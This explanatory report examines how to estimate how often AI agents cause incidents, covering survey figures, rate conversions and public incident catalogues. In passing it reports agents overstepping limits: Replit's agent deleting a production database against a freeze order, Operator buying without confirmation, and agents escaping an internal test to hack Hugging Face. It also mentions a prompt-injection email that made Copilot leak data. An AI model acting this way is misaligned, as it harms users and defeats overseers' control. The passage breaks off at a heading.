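# How often AI agents cause incidents, and why the base rate is hard to estimate

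## What a base rate requires, and what counts as an AI agent incident

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable cases. Forecasts usually start from one. For example, an underwriter pricing a policy for a young driver starts with the claims of other young drivers. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. Companies now let agents answer customers, rewrite software and move money, and some of these agents have caused losses. Anyone about to deploy an agent would want to know how often that happens, but there is no agreed figure.

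An AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. Developers add instructions (what the agent is for and what it must not do), tools (software functions the model can call, such as a search of an order database), permissions that limit what those tools may do, and infrastructure that connects and logs everything. The agent's configuration is the model and all these other parts as they stand at a given time. A run is one execution of one task, from start to finish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure agents, stresses that an agent combines many technologies. Developers can retrain the model on private data, join several agents into a team, or add a voice model. A change to any part creates a new configuration, which may have a different incident rate.

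A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The retailer defines an incident as any wrongful refund or wrongful disclosure of customer data that costs more than £1,000. A pilot of 60,000 runs had no incidents, but it used an older model, and staff approved each refund before it was paid. In production, the agent will make 600,000 runs a year and issue refunds without approval. This jump in volume is realistic. Trout and colleagues report, based on anecdotal evidence from an insurer's partners, that a company's AI usage "goes through a phase change" when it moves from pilot to production.

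The retailer's risk manager needs the expected number of incidents in a year, and some idea of how bad a bad year could be, to set money aside and decide which controls are worth their cost. An insurer needs the expected frequency and the expected cost per incident, because it multiplies them to get the starting point for the premium. Most insurers do not yet charge for this risk. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents as of March 2026 was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention agents nor price them. The executive who approves the deployment only needs to know whether the rate is above or below what the company will tolerate, which can sometimes be determined even when the exact rate is unknown.

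All of them are asking for the same quantity:

rate = number of incidents ÷ exposure

A base rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, such as runs, agents or years of operation. Both numbers are hard to measure.

### What goes into the count

In this report, an incident is an event in which an agent's action, or its compromise by an attacker, caused harm above a stated threshold. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but was stopped or happened to do no harm. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) define "incident" differently, including near misses as well as harm events but excluding security incidents, in which outsiders compromise the AI system. They do not present this definition as ideal, and they note that no consensus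 definition had emerged as of July 2025.

Including near misses suits Wei and Heim's purpose of helping industries learn from mistakes, but it works badly for forecasting losses. Suppose that during the retailer's pilot, staff turned down three wrongful refunds of more than 1,000 pounds each. The pilot had three incidents by Wei and Heim's definition and none by the retailer's. Both counts are correct, but the count of zero includes the effect of the human approver. The count of three describes the agent alone, which is what the retailer plans to deploy. At the same frequency, it would pay out about thirty such refunds a year.

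Which cases count as agent incidents depends heavily on the definition. Trout and colleagues list Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy that the airline then had to honour, among the failures of AI agents. A strict count would leave out such a case, because a chatbot that only answers questions takes no action through a tool. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. That was clearly an agent's action, but whether it counts depends on the price of the purchase and where the threshold is set. Almost any definition would include the case of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database after its user had told it to freeze all changes.

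Counting incidents above a threshold also doesn't show how severe each one was. Rabanser and colleagues use the classical formula in which risk is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its expected severity, and a rate gives only the probability. A refund error of 1,100 pounds and a leak that costs two million each add one to the retailer's count. Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues think this is happening now, with fewer incidents per unit of use but larger losses in the worst of them.

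### When a past rate predicts a future one

A rate computed from the past carries over to the future under four conditions:

1. The definition of the event stays fixed, across time and across the people who count.
2. The count is complete, or misses a known share.
3. Someone has measured the exposure.
4. The future cases resemble the past ones.

The death rate on American roads comes close to meeting all four requirements, as NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) shows. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, counts a death if it occurs within 30 days of a crash that involved a motor vehicle on a public road. Its database is a census of fatal crashes rather than a sample. The Federal Highway Administration estimates the miles driven. Most of the cars, roads and drivers are the same from one year to the next.

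The result is a usable rate. From 2014 to 2025, it stayed between 1.08 and 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, with 1.10 projected for 2025. It changed by less than 8% from one year to the next, except in 2020, when it rose by 21%. The definition, the census and the mileage estimates were still in place that year, but because of the pandemic, new cases no longer resembled past ones.

Every condition is harder to meet for AI agents, starting with the definition of an incident. Even the retailer's rule leaves some cases open. If one fraudster talks the agent into forty wrongful refunds of 30 pounds each, the retailer loses 1,200 pounds, but the rule doesn't specify whether that is one incident or forty events below the threshold. The retailer can choose either answer, as long as it writes the choice down before it starts counting.

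Counting every incident is harder. A road death leaves a police report, but a customer who wrongly receives a refund has little reason to report it. The detection probability is the chance that someone notices and records an incident once it has happened, and the recorded rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by this probability. A retailer that catches one wrongful refund in four will record a quarter of the true rate. In the pilot, staff checked every refund but did not have to read the rest of the conversation to approve it, so the count of zero disclosures of customer data may only mean that nobody noticed any.

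Exposure matters because usage is growing so fast that the number of incidents can rise even while the rate per use falls. Trout and colleagues give an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm that led their report. From 2023 to 2025, the company's index of incidents with frontier AI grew by roughly 100% a year and its index of usage by roughly 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents multiplied by about 4 and usage by about 20, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. A reader who saw only the count would have concluded that AI was becoming more dangerous to use. The estimate illustrates why exposure matters, but it is weak evidence about agents because it combines very different kinds of harm and use, and Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

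A base rate is useful only if past cases resemble future ones, and agents meet this condition least well. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about eight months for agentic AI, compared with about ten years for cars, so they expect models built on past losses to lag behind. They are writing about whole markets, but a single deployment can change even more abruptly, since a company can replace the model or widen the agent's permissions in an afternoon. The retailer's planned deployment differs from its pilot in two known ways, the newer model and the lack of an approver. The newer model might be more or less careful, but removing the approver is very unlikely to reduce the number of wrongful refunds.

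### Which cases are comparable

A reference class is the set of cases treated as comparable. Choosing one raises a problem that philosophers associate with Hans Reichenbach. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and nothing about the case itself determines which class is the right one. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 the traffic death rate per 100 million miles was 0.99 for the whole United States, 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. A driver from Minnesota who crosses Mississippi at night belongs to all three populations and also to the class of night drivers. The retailer's agent is likewise a customer-service agent, an agent that can pay out money, an agent built on a particular model, and a successor to the pilot. Some philosophers have treated the problem as a flaw in the view that probabilities are frequencies. Others reply that some form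 of the problem arises under every account of probability informative enough to guide action.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 paper in the philosophy of science, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with thousands of policies can see which of its groupings predicted claims well and regroup. The retailer can't do this, because it has only one agent and one decision to make.

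Narrowing the class until it fits perfectly doesn't help, because the class then contains only the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, illustrate the trade-off with a publisher predicting a book's sales. All hardcover novels provide a solid distribution of sales, but they may be too varied to be a useful guide to this book. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but the new book's sales may well fall outside the range of theirs. Books on the same topic might be the best compromise.

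Although the choice of class is so open, Kahneman and Tversky argue that people make worse predictions without one. They distinguish singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out, and find that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. For example, scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take despite long experience of missed schedules. The remedy, which they call the external approach and later writers call the outside view, is to ask first how such cases usually go and then what is special about this one. They admitted that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedures they recommended.

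Forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community have since provided some evidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Comparison classes were the first of ten items in the training, so the gain can't be attributed to them alone. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained a text classifier on 200 written rationales, half of which used a comparison class, and applied it to the tournament data. They found that top forecasters used comparison classes more often. This is a correlation, and top forecasters differ from the rest in other ways. Karvetski and colleagues also concede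 that insight into an unusual case will sometimes produce a better forecast than a crude class of dissimilar cases.

That concession matters more for agents than for elections or missile tests, because the available reference classes are cruder. The outside view is still the better place to start. A team that reasons only from the inside will list the ways the refund agent could fail, judge each unlikely, and conclude that the agent is safe. Kahneman and Tversky point out that this is a mistake because, when many things could go wrong, the chance that at least one of them does may be substantial even though each is improbable.

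### The unit changes the number

The same arithmetic applies to repetition. If each run has probability p of causing an incident, and the runs are independent, then the probability of at least one incident in n runs is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one in a million of the retailer's runs causes an incident. This rate and the six tool calls per run assumed in the table are only illustrative.

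| Unit | Activity in a year | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action (one tool call) | 3.6 million actions | 1 incident in 6 million actions |
| Run | 600,000 runs | 1 incident in 1 million runs |
| Agent-year | 1 agent | 0.6 incidents expected; 45% chance of at least one |
| Organisation-year, for a company with ten such agents | 1 organisation | 6 incidents expected; 99.8% chance of at least one |

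The agent behaves the same way in every row. A vendor could truthfully advertise one failure in six million actions while a risk manager truthfully warned the board of a nearly even chance of an incident this year. Older safety fields have the same difficulty. Among the targets that Rabanser and colleagues collect, the US aviation regulator allows one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, while a strict industrial standard requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Nobody can tell which target is more demanding without knowing how many hours, or how many occasions for failure, the second figure covers.

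The conversion matters most for figures about organisations. The share of companies in a survey that had at least one agent incident is an estimate of P, which depends on n as much as on p. If two companies use the same agent, with a one-in-a-million incident rate per run, the one that makes 60,000 runs a year has a 6% chance of reporting an incident, and the one that makes 600,000 has a 45% chance. Surveys of agent incidents disagree widely, and differences in the number of runs alone could explain much of the disagreement.

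The formula makes a weak assumption that runs are independent. Runs of one agent share a model, a set of instructions and a refund tool, so a single fault can cause incidents in many of them on the same afternoon. If the retailer's incidents always arrive in batches of ten, the expected number in a year is still 0.6, but the chance of having any drops from 45% to about 6%, and a year with any incidents has at least ten. This would matter little to a risk manager who plans for an average year, but it would matter to an insurer, who has to hold capital against the bad years.

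By the same formula, an agent that causes one incident per million runs would have a 94% chance of completing the retailer's 60,000 pilot runs without an incident. A much worse agent would often do so too, so the pilot's clean record sets only a loose upper limit on the incident rate. That limit applies to the older model with a person checking its refunds.

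## Reading survey figures on agent incidents

Most published figures on how often agents cause incidents come from surveys of companies, and range from about one company in five to nearly all of them. The lowest is from NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, in which 19.5% of 164 security and data leaders said their organisation had had a security incident related to AI agents. The highest is from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of 804 executives reported a "disruptive" incident. Both surveys covered companies with revenue of roughly $500 million or more, and they were only a few months apart.

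Other surveys fall in between. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed IT and security professionals for Token Security and found that 65% of organisations had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. In a similar survey for Zenity, which it had published five days earlier, the figure was 47% (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). TechInformed reports that in a survey for Cequence Security by Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, 65% of respondents said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, and 29% said this had a measurable impact.

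Three software companies reported figures close to 90%: Gravitee (2026), AvePoint in *The State of AI 2026* (2026), and ServiceNow. ServiceNow also published national results, covered in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* and Mint's *Majority of Indian firms hit by AI agent incident*. Market Business News reports that 80% of executives in a survey commissioned by IBM said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders.

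| Survey | Who answered | When | Event | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders | Aug–Sep 2025 | Security incident related to AI agents | None stated | 19.5% |
| EMA for Cequence (TechInformed) | 202 IT and security decision-makers | Published 2026 | Out-of-scope action with measurable impact | None stated | 29% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Sep and Nov 2025 | Security incident involving an agent | Past year | 47% |
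| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | Jan 2026 | Agent-related incident | Past year | 65% |
| EMA for Cequence (TechInformed) | The same 202 | Published 2026 | Out-of-scope action, harmful or not | None stated | 65% |
| IBM and Censuswide (Market Business News) | 3,221 executives | Sep 2026 | AI-related incident that reached senior leaders | Past year | 80% |
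| Gravitee | 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents | Published 2026 | Security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected" | Past year | 88% |
| AvePoint | 750 respondents | Published 2026 | At least one agent-related breach | Past year | 88.4% |
| ServiceNow | More than 3,700 security leaders | Published 2026 | Agent security incident | Past year | 90% (UK 88%, India 92%) |
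| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | 804 executives | Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | Disruptive agent-related incident | None stated | 98% |

Sample size can't explain the spread. If a survey draws n organisations at random and a share s of them answers yes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). For 65% of 418 respondents, that is about 5 points. The widest margin in the table, for EMA's 65%, is under 7 points. The two Cloud Security Alliance results are 18 points apart, although the same organisation surveyed the same kind of professional both times.

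### Different events under one name

Much of the spread in survey figures comes from what the sponsors counted. EMA's results are the clearest example because they separate harm from near misses. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported measurable impact, 36% reported a near miss caught before it did material damage, just over a third knew of no out-of-scope action, and 1% were unsure. The 29% is the relevant figure for how often agents do harm.

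EMA and Token Security both report a figure of 65%, but the two figures measure different things. The Cloud Security Alliance states that no respondent to the Token Security survey reported an incident with zero material business impact, so all of that survey's 65% had suffered some harm. The comparable EMA figure is 29%, which is 36 points lower.

The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys also counted different things. Zenity's figure is for security incidents, while Token Security's is for "agent-related incidents". Infosecurity Magazine lists unintended actions in business processes, which 41% reported, among the consequences of the incidents in the Token survey. An agent sending a customer the wrong invoice would fit Token's wording more easily than Zenity's.

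An earlier survey by SailPoint, which sells identity-security software, shows how much an incident figure depends on which event the survey asks about. In Express Computer's *SailPoint research highlights rapid AI agent adoption*, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, while 23% said someone had tricked their agents into revealing access credentials. The same people answered about the same agents, so the 57-point gap reflects only the difference in the event.

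Surveys that list more kinds of event report higher totals. AvePoint's 88.4% includes any organisation that had at least one of seven kinds of agent breach. One kind, insufficient logging that hindered an investigation (7.1%), is a weakness rather than an event. Another is the creation or misuse of unauthorised agent identities (30.1%). The kind closest to a wrongful refund, an unauthorised action by an autonomous agent, affected 34.1% of organisations.

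Gravitee's 88% combines experienced and suspected incidents, and Gravitee did not publish the split. Some suspicions may be unfounded, so 88% is an upper limit on the share of respondents who knew of an actual incident. IBM's 80% measures escalation within companies, so it would include a firm whose managers report every mishap upwards but exclude one that hid a serious breach from its board. Market Business News reports that IBM's description covers AI-driven decision errors as well as agent failures and security breaches.

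A narrow definition can lower the figure just as much. IBM's annual data breach study (2025) found that 13% of organisations had reported breaches of AI models or applications. For the same year, AvePoint reported that 75.1% had a breach related to generative AI. A breach of a model means that somebody got into it, while AvePoint's 2026 results for generative AI include chatbots that wrote inaccurate text (40.1%) and coding assistants that produced insecure code (33.6%).

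### Who answered, and who asked

Including companies that don't use agents lowers a survey's incident rate, because those companies can't have agent incidents. In NeuralTrust's sample, 46% had not yet started using agents and another 40% were still running pilots. If none of the companies that hadn't started had an incident, the share among the rest is 19.5 ÷ 54, or 36%. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise sample had agents operating in live systems. Adjusting for non-users narrows the gap between the surveys' figures of 19.5% and 98%, but most of it remains.

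The respondents' jobs may account for more. NeuralTrust surveyed people who run security, and they answered about security incidents. Economist Enterprise asked business decision-makers about disruption, which could include an agent that stopped working. The samples also differ in company size, and so in the number of agent runs. About half of EMA's respondents worked at firms with 1,000 to 2,499 employees, while the Cloud Security Alliance included organisations of any size.

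Every sponsor in the table sells something related to its survey's findings. Token Security and Zenity each paid for their survey and helped write the questionnaire, although the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. Rubrik sells software that reverses agents' mistakes, and the study it supported found that only 30% of organisations had robust, tested ways to do so. A sponsor can get a high figure without inventing any answers by defining the event broadly, offering a long list of examples or publishing the most striking of several results.

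Commercial interest is a poor explanation for the spread in the figures, because NeuralTrust also sells security for agents and has the lowest figure. The sponsors' commercial interest does suggest that the errors lean towards overstatement, but the size of that bias is hard to measure while no sponsor benefits from low numbers.

Recruitment can affect a survey's result as much as wording. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the number of people who responded online but not the number it invited. Someone whose agent recently deleted a database may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about agent incidents than someone with nothing to report. If 47% of organisations really had an incident, and people from those organisations were twice as likely to respond, the survey would show 94 ÷ (94 + 53), or 64%. A twofold difference in willingness to respond is therefore enough to produce the gap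 between the Zenity and Token results. The margin of error would not reflect this bias, because it assumes that everyone was equally likely to take part.

### Incidents that respondents cannot see or remember

Surveys can also undercount incidents, because nobody can report an incident caused by an agent that nobody has found. In the Token Security survey, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% said they were highly confident that they could see their agents. Since 68 and 82 add up to 150, at least half of the respondents must be in both groups.

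Other surveys also suggest that organizations have limited visibility into their agents. Only 19% of ServiceNow's respondents could see more than 90% of their agents in real time, and 29% had found unregistered agents in production. In the Zenity survey, 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence.

People also seem to treat "I don't know of any" as "there were none". In EMA's sample, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. With records that poor, many respondents had no good way to rule out an out-of-scope action, yet only 1% said they were unsure.

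AvePoint reports a related pattern, which it calls a paradox. Most respondents are confident that they can prevent unauthorised access, but most of these confident respondents still had an incident. Incidents were less common among the "extremely confident" (62%) than among the "very confident" (72%). This could be because the most confident companies are safer or because they look less hard for incidents, and the answers fit both explanations.

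Memory errors can make survey counts too low or too high. People forget small incidents, and they tend to think of memorable ones as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. A bad incident from 14 months ago can end up in an answer about the past 12. A question that sets no time period, such as NeuralTrust's, avoids telescoping but cannot give a yearly rate, because the answer covers however long the company has used agents.

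### From a share to a rate

Even a perfect survey of this kind would give only the share of organisations with at least one incident, and estimating the number of incidents from that share requires assumptions.

The simplest assumption is that every organisation expects the same number of incidents a year, λ, and that incidents happen independently. The yearly count then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. The probability of no incidents is e^(−λ), so the share of organisations with at least one is

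s = 1 − e^(−λ), which gives λ = −ln(1 − s)

For s = 65%, λ is 1.05 incidents a year.

Organisations obviously don't all have the same rate. A company with three pilots has less to go wrong than one with 2,000 live agents. Statisticians often allow for this by letting λ vary between organisations according to a gamma distribution, whose shape parameter k sets how unequal the rates are (a smaller k means more inequality). If m is the average rate, then

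s = 1 − (1 + m/k)^(−k), which gives m = k × ((1 − s)^(−1/k) − 1)

With k = 0.5, the same 65% implies an average of 3.6 incidents a year. Half of the organisations would have an expected rate below 1.6 a year, and a tenth would have one above 9.7. The average is higher because the survey counts an organisation with twenty incidents as one yes, the same as an organisation with one.

| Share with at least one incident | Incidents a year, same rate everywhere | Incidents a year, unequal rates (k = 0.5) | Per agent, if each organisation has 100 | Per agent, if each organisation has 1,000 |
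|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.0022–0.0028 | 0.0002–0.0003 |
| 47% | 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.006–0.013 | 0.0006–0.0013 |
| 65% | 1.05 | 3.6 | 0.010–0.036 | 0.0010–0.0036 |
| 88% | 2.1 | 34 | 0.021–0.34 | 0.002–0.034 |

The choice of assumption hardly affects the estimated incident rate when the share of companies reporting an incident is low, but at 88% it changes the estimate by a factor of 16. High shares are a poor guide to rates because once nearly every company has had an incident, additional incidents barely raise the share. Sampling error could not explain the differences between surveys, but it is a serious problem when estimating rates from high shares. AvePoint's 88.4% has a margin of error of about 2 points, and if rates are unequal, that margin alone covers averages from about 25 to 57 incidents a year.

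IBM (2026) asked 2,000 technology executives for a count of agent incidents and reports an average of 54 per organisation in the previous year. It counted any unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct. Respondents classed 17% of these incidents, or about nine a year, as high severity, meaning they took more than four hours to contain. Of the high-severity incidents, 37%, or about 3.4 a year, led to data exposure or a security breach.

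IBM's averages can be used to check the conversion. If every organisation had the same expected number of incidents, 54, almost all would have at least one. If rates are unequal, with k = 0.5, an average of 54 means that 90% of organisations have at least one incident of any kind. By the same formula, 77% would have at least one high-severity incident, and 64% at least one that exposed data or breached security. These figures are close to the published range of 65% to 90%, so surveys of a single population of companies could produce most of that range if their sponsors differed only in the threshold they set for harm.

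The match is only suggestive. The value of k is an assumption, and with k = 1 the three shares become 98%, 90% and 77%. Few executives can recall 54 separate events, so many of IBM's respondents must have guessed or relied on records of unknown quality. A few very large answers could also have raised the average.

The conversion also helps in judging whether incidents became more common between the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys. The surveys were only about three months apart and both covered the past year, so their periods overlap by about nine months. If every organisation had the same rate, the rise from 0.63 to 1.05 incidents per organisation would require at least 0.42 in the three months that only the later survey covers. That is a yearly pace of 1.7, nearly three times the earlier rate. Growth that fast is possible, but the differences in wording and recruitment are a simpler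 explanation.

If each incident is detected with probability d, the survey measures d × λ instead of λ. Among companies averaging 2.1 incidents a year, 88% would report at least one if respondents knew of every incident, and 65% would if they knew of half.

### Dividing by the number of agents

A yearly rate per organisation still depends on both how agents behave and how many the organisation runs. ServiceNow reports that 49% of organisations run between 100 and 999 agents and that 35% run more than 1,000. ITPro reports similar shares for British firms, at 51% and 38%. The table therefore divides the yearly rate by 100 and by 1,000. For the 65% figure, the result is between one incident a year per 1,000 agents and one per 28 agents.

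Those fleet sizes come from ServiceNow's sample, and other samples look very different. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that more than 43% of EMA's respondents ran six to 20 agents, and nearly 40% ran more than 20. If a company with 20 agents and a company with 1,000 have the same number of incidents, the smaller fleet's rate per agent is 50 times higher.

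Part of this difference may come from how each respondent defines an agent. ServiceNow's larger numbers could include every small assistant an employee has set up, while a company with 12 agents may count only those that run a business process. The two kinds do very different amounts of work, so a rate per agent is a weak measure even when the count is right.

Dividing incidents by agents also assumes that twice as many agents cause twice as many incidents, which IBM's results call into question. Companies that built controls into their AI systems reported 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance, even though they deployed 16 times as many agents. If both comparisons involve the same two groups, the companies relying on manual governance reported about 21 times as many incidents per agent. The companies with built-in controls may differ in many other ways and may define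 an incident more strictly, but a single rate per agent would not describe both groups.

### What a repeated question can show

Despite these problems, surveys are useful because they reach incidents that never become public. According to Infosecurity Magazine, only seven organisations (3.5%) in EMA's sample said they most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. Most of the others usually hear of it first from inside the company, and the news can easily stay there. The Token Security survey alone found about 270 organisations with an incident, none of which had to make it public to be counted.

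A survey can also show a trend if the sponsor asks the same question of the same kind of people every year. Biases that stay constant largely cancel out in the comparison. For example, if a survey overstates incidents by half in both years, it still shows correctly whether the number has doubled.

AvePoint's annual survey is the best test available. The share of organisations with a breach related to generative AI rose from 75.1% in 2025 to 89.5% in 2026. With 750 respondents in each year, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points, so a rise of 14.4 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The direction is believable if AvePoint used the same definition and recruitment method in both years.

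There is some reason to doubt the reported rise. In 2026, AvePoint measured agent breaches separately for the first time, and reading a second list of things that can go wrong with AI may have helped respondents remember more of them. After a year of news about AI failures, people may also have called events breaches that they would previously have called glitches. On the other hand, the share of respondents who didn't know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6%. Companies that see less should report fewer breaches, so the true rise may be larger than the reported one.

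The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. If all organisations have the same rate, the average rose 62%, from 1.39 breaches a year to 2.25. With unequal rates and k = 0.5, it rose almost sixfold, from 7.6 to 45. Use also grew, with AvePoint's figure for access to approved generative AI tools rising 39%, from 29.0% to 40.3%. After allowing for that, breaches per unit of access rose by about 17% on the first assumption and more than fourfold on the second. The survey supports the claim that more companies are having trouble with generative AI, but it can't show how much riskier the technology became to use.

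The difference between Gravitee's 82% and 88% figures gives no usable information about a trend, because the two surveys covered different events, countries and respondents. The first, *82% of U.S. Companies Have Seen AI Agents ‘Go Rogue’* (2025), gives the share of American companies using agents that had seen them act unexpectedly, which included making incorrect decisions. The 88% figure, published a few months later, covers American and British firms and refers to experienced or suspected security and privacy incidents.

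### A checklist, applied to the retailer

The retailer's risk manager has read a claim that 65% of companies had an agent incident last year. She can ask seven questions to decide what she can use the figure for.

1. What was the exact question, and what is each percentage a share of? News reports often get this wrong. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* attributes losses of $1 million to $10 million to 40% of the organisations that had a breach. In fact NeuralTrust asked all 164 respondents what a significant incident might cost them, and only about 32 had had any incident. SecureWorld presents EMA's 29% as a share of the 65% with out-of-scope actions, although 29% and 36% add up to 65% and so must both be shares of the whole sample. In the Token Security survey, the percentages for types of damage do refer only to organisations with incidents,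 as The Paypers makes clear. Financial losses affected 35% of that group, or 23% of all respondents.

2. Does the event match the decision? The retailer counts wrongful refunds and disclosures that cost more than £1,000. The 23% with financial losses is a much better match than the 65%, though the survey sets no minimum loss.

3. Could every respondent have had the event? The sample includes organisations of all sizes, and few of them may run an agent that pays out money. Only 13% described their agents as fully autonomous, which is how the retailer's agent will issue refunds. Its risk could well be higher than that of the typical respondent.

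4. What period do the answers cover? They cover the year up to January 2026, and therefore older models than the one the retailer will use.

5. What would respondents have missed? An organisation that never notices its wrongful refunds cannot report them. If respondents noticed half of their incidents, the risk manager should double the rate.

6. Who paid, who wrote the questions and how did they find respondents? Token Security sells protection for agents and helped to write the questionnaire, and people chose whether to respond. The risk manager can look for a survey with a similar event and a different sponsor. EMA's 29% with measurable impact is a reasonable choice. It is close to 23%, which is mildly reassuring, although "measurable impact" also includes harm other than financial loss.

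7. How much activity produced the incidents? Neither survey gives a number of runs, so she has to assume one.

A 23% share implies 0.26 incidents per organisation a year if all organisations have the same rate, and up to 0.34 if rates are unequal. Dividing by ServiceNow's fleet sizes of 100 to 1,000 agents gives between 0.0003 and 0.0034 incidents per agent a year. The retailer's agent will make 600,000 runs a year, far more than an ordinary office assistant. If the average agent in the survey makes 5,000 runs a year, which is purely a guess, the retailer's agent makes as many runs as 120 of them and should cause between 0.03 and 0.4 incidents a year.

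EMA's 29% share of companies harmed implies 0.34 to 0.49 incidents per organisation. With about 20 agents in each organisation, the retailer would expect two or three incidents a year. The share of companies harmed is nearly the same in both surveys, but the resulting estimates differ by as much as a factor of 100, mostly because the number of agents per organisation differs. If the average agent made 500 runs instead of 5,000, both estimates would be ten times higher.

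This range is too wide for the risk manager to budget from, but she can use it to challenge anyone who proposes planning for zero incidents because the pilot had none. To narrow it, she needs to know how many runs produced the incidents, but the surveys count companies.

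## What public incident catalogues can and cannot show

An incident catalogue is a public collection of reported incidents, near misses or demonstrated weaknesses. It lists individual events with their sources, whereas a survey counts companies. A retailer's risk manager could count the wrongful refunds in a catalogue, but she could not calculate a rate from that count, because nobody knows the total number of agent runs or what share of wrongful refunds became public.

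### From reports to records

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including older incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a link to a source and a quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. The quotations show that somebody reported each event, but Kumar and colleagues did not try to confirm the reports.

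The total also depends on what counts as one record. Several reports of the same event count as one record, and so does an attack campaign with many victims. A weakness and a later attack that exploits it count as two only if the attack has its own source and its own harm to assess. A fraudster who talks the retailer's agent into forty refunds would therefore be one record. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack would presumably also be one record. Anyone who wanted a rate per run would have to go back to the sources and recount.

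### What the 24% measures

Kumar and colleagues separate realised harm, which happened, from demonstrated harm, which somebody showed to be possible. When Replit's agent deleted a production database, that counted as realised harm. A 2025 finding that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data counts as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage mostly reflects how the events became public, as the figures for all 487 records show, so it is not the chance that an agent failure does damage.

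| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, or attempted attack, in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness in a product, reported through responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Security researchers try to report weaknesses before anyone exploits them, so their findings almost never involve actual harm. Journalists usually write about an agent because it caused harm. The share of catalogued incidents that involve actual harm therefore falls in years when researchers publish more relative to journalists.

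If the 336 records are independent, the 95% interval around the 24% is 20–29%. But records from the same website tend to be similar, so Kumar and colleagues also resampled whole websites instead of single records, which widened the interval to 15–38%. The largest source, a security research site, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, solely because the mix of sources changes.

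Both intervals describe only the contents of the registry. Kumar and colleagues state that no count in their paper estimates how often such events occur among deployed agents. They have no denominator, since nobody recorded the agents and runs that caused no trouble. Their count of incidents also depends on who publishes, and companies seldom announce that a control worked. The disclaimer is more credible because their employer sells security products for agents and could have benefited from a frightening rate.

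The numerator is also far from complete. Kumar and colleagues found 81 harmful cases over almost five years, while roughly 270 organisations in the Token Security survey reported an incident for a single year. The definitions differ, so the ratio of these figures can't be used as the probability that an incident is detected, but most incidents clearly never reach a catalogue.

### Why autonomous agents look worse

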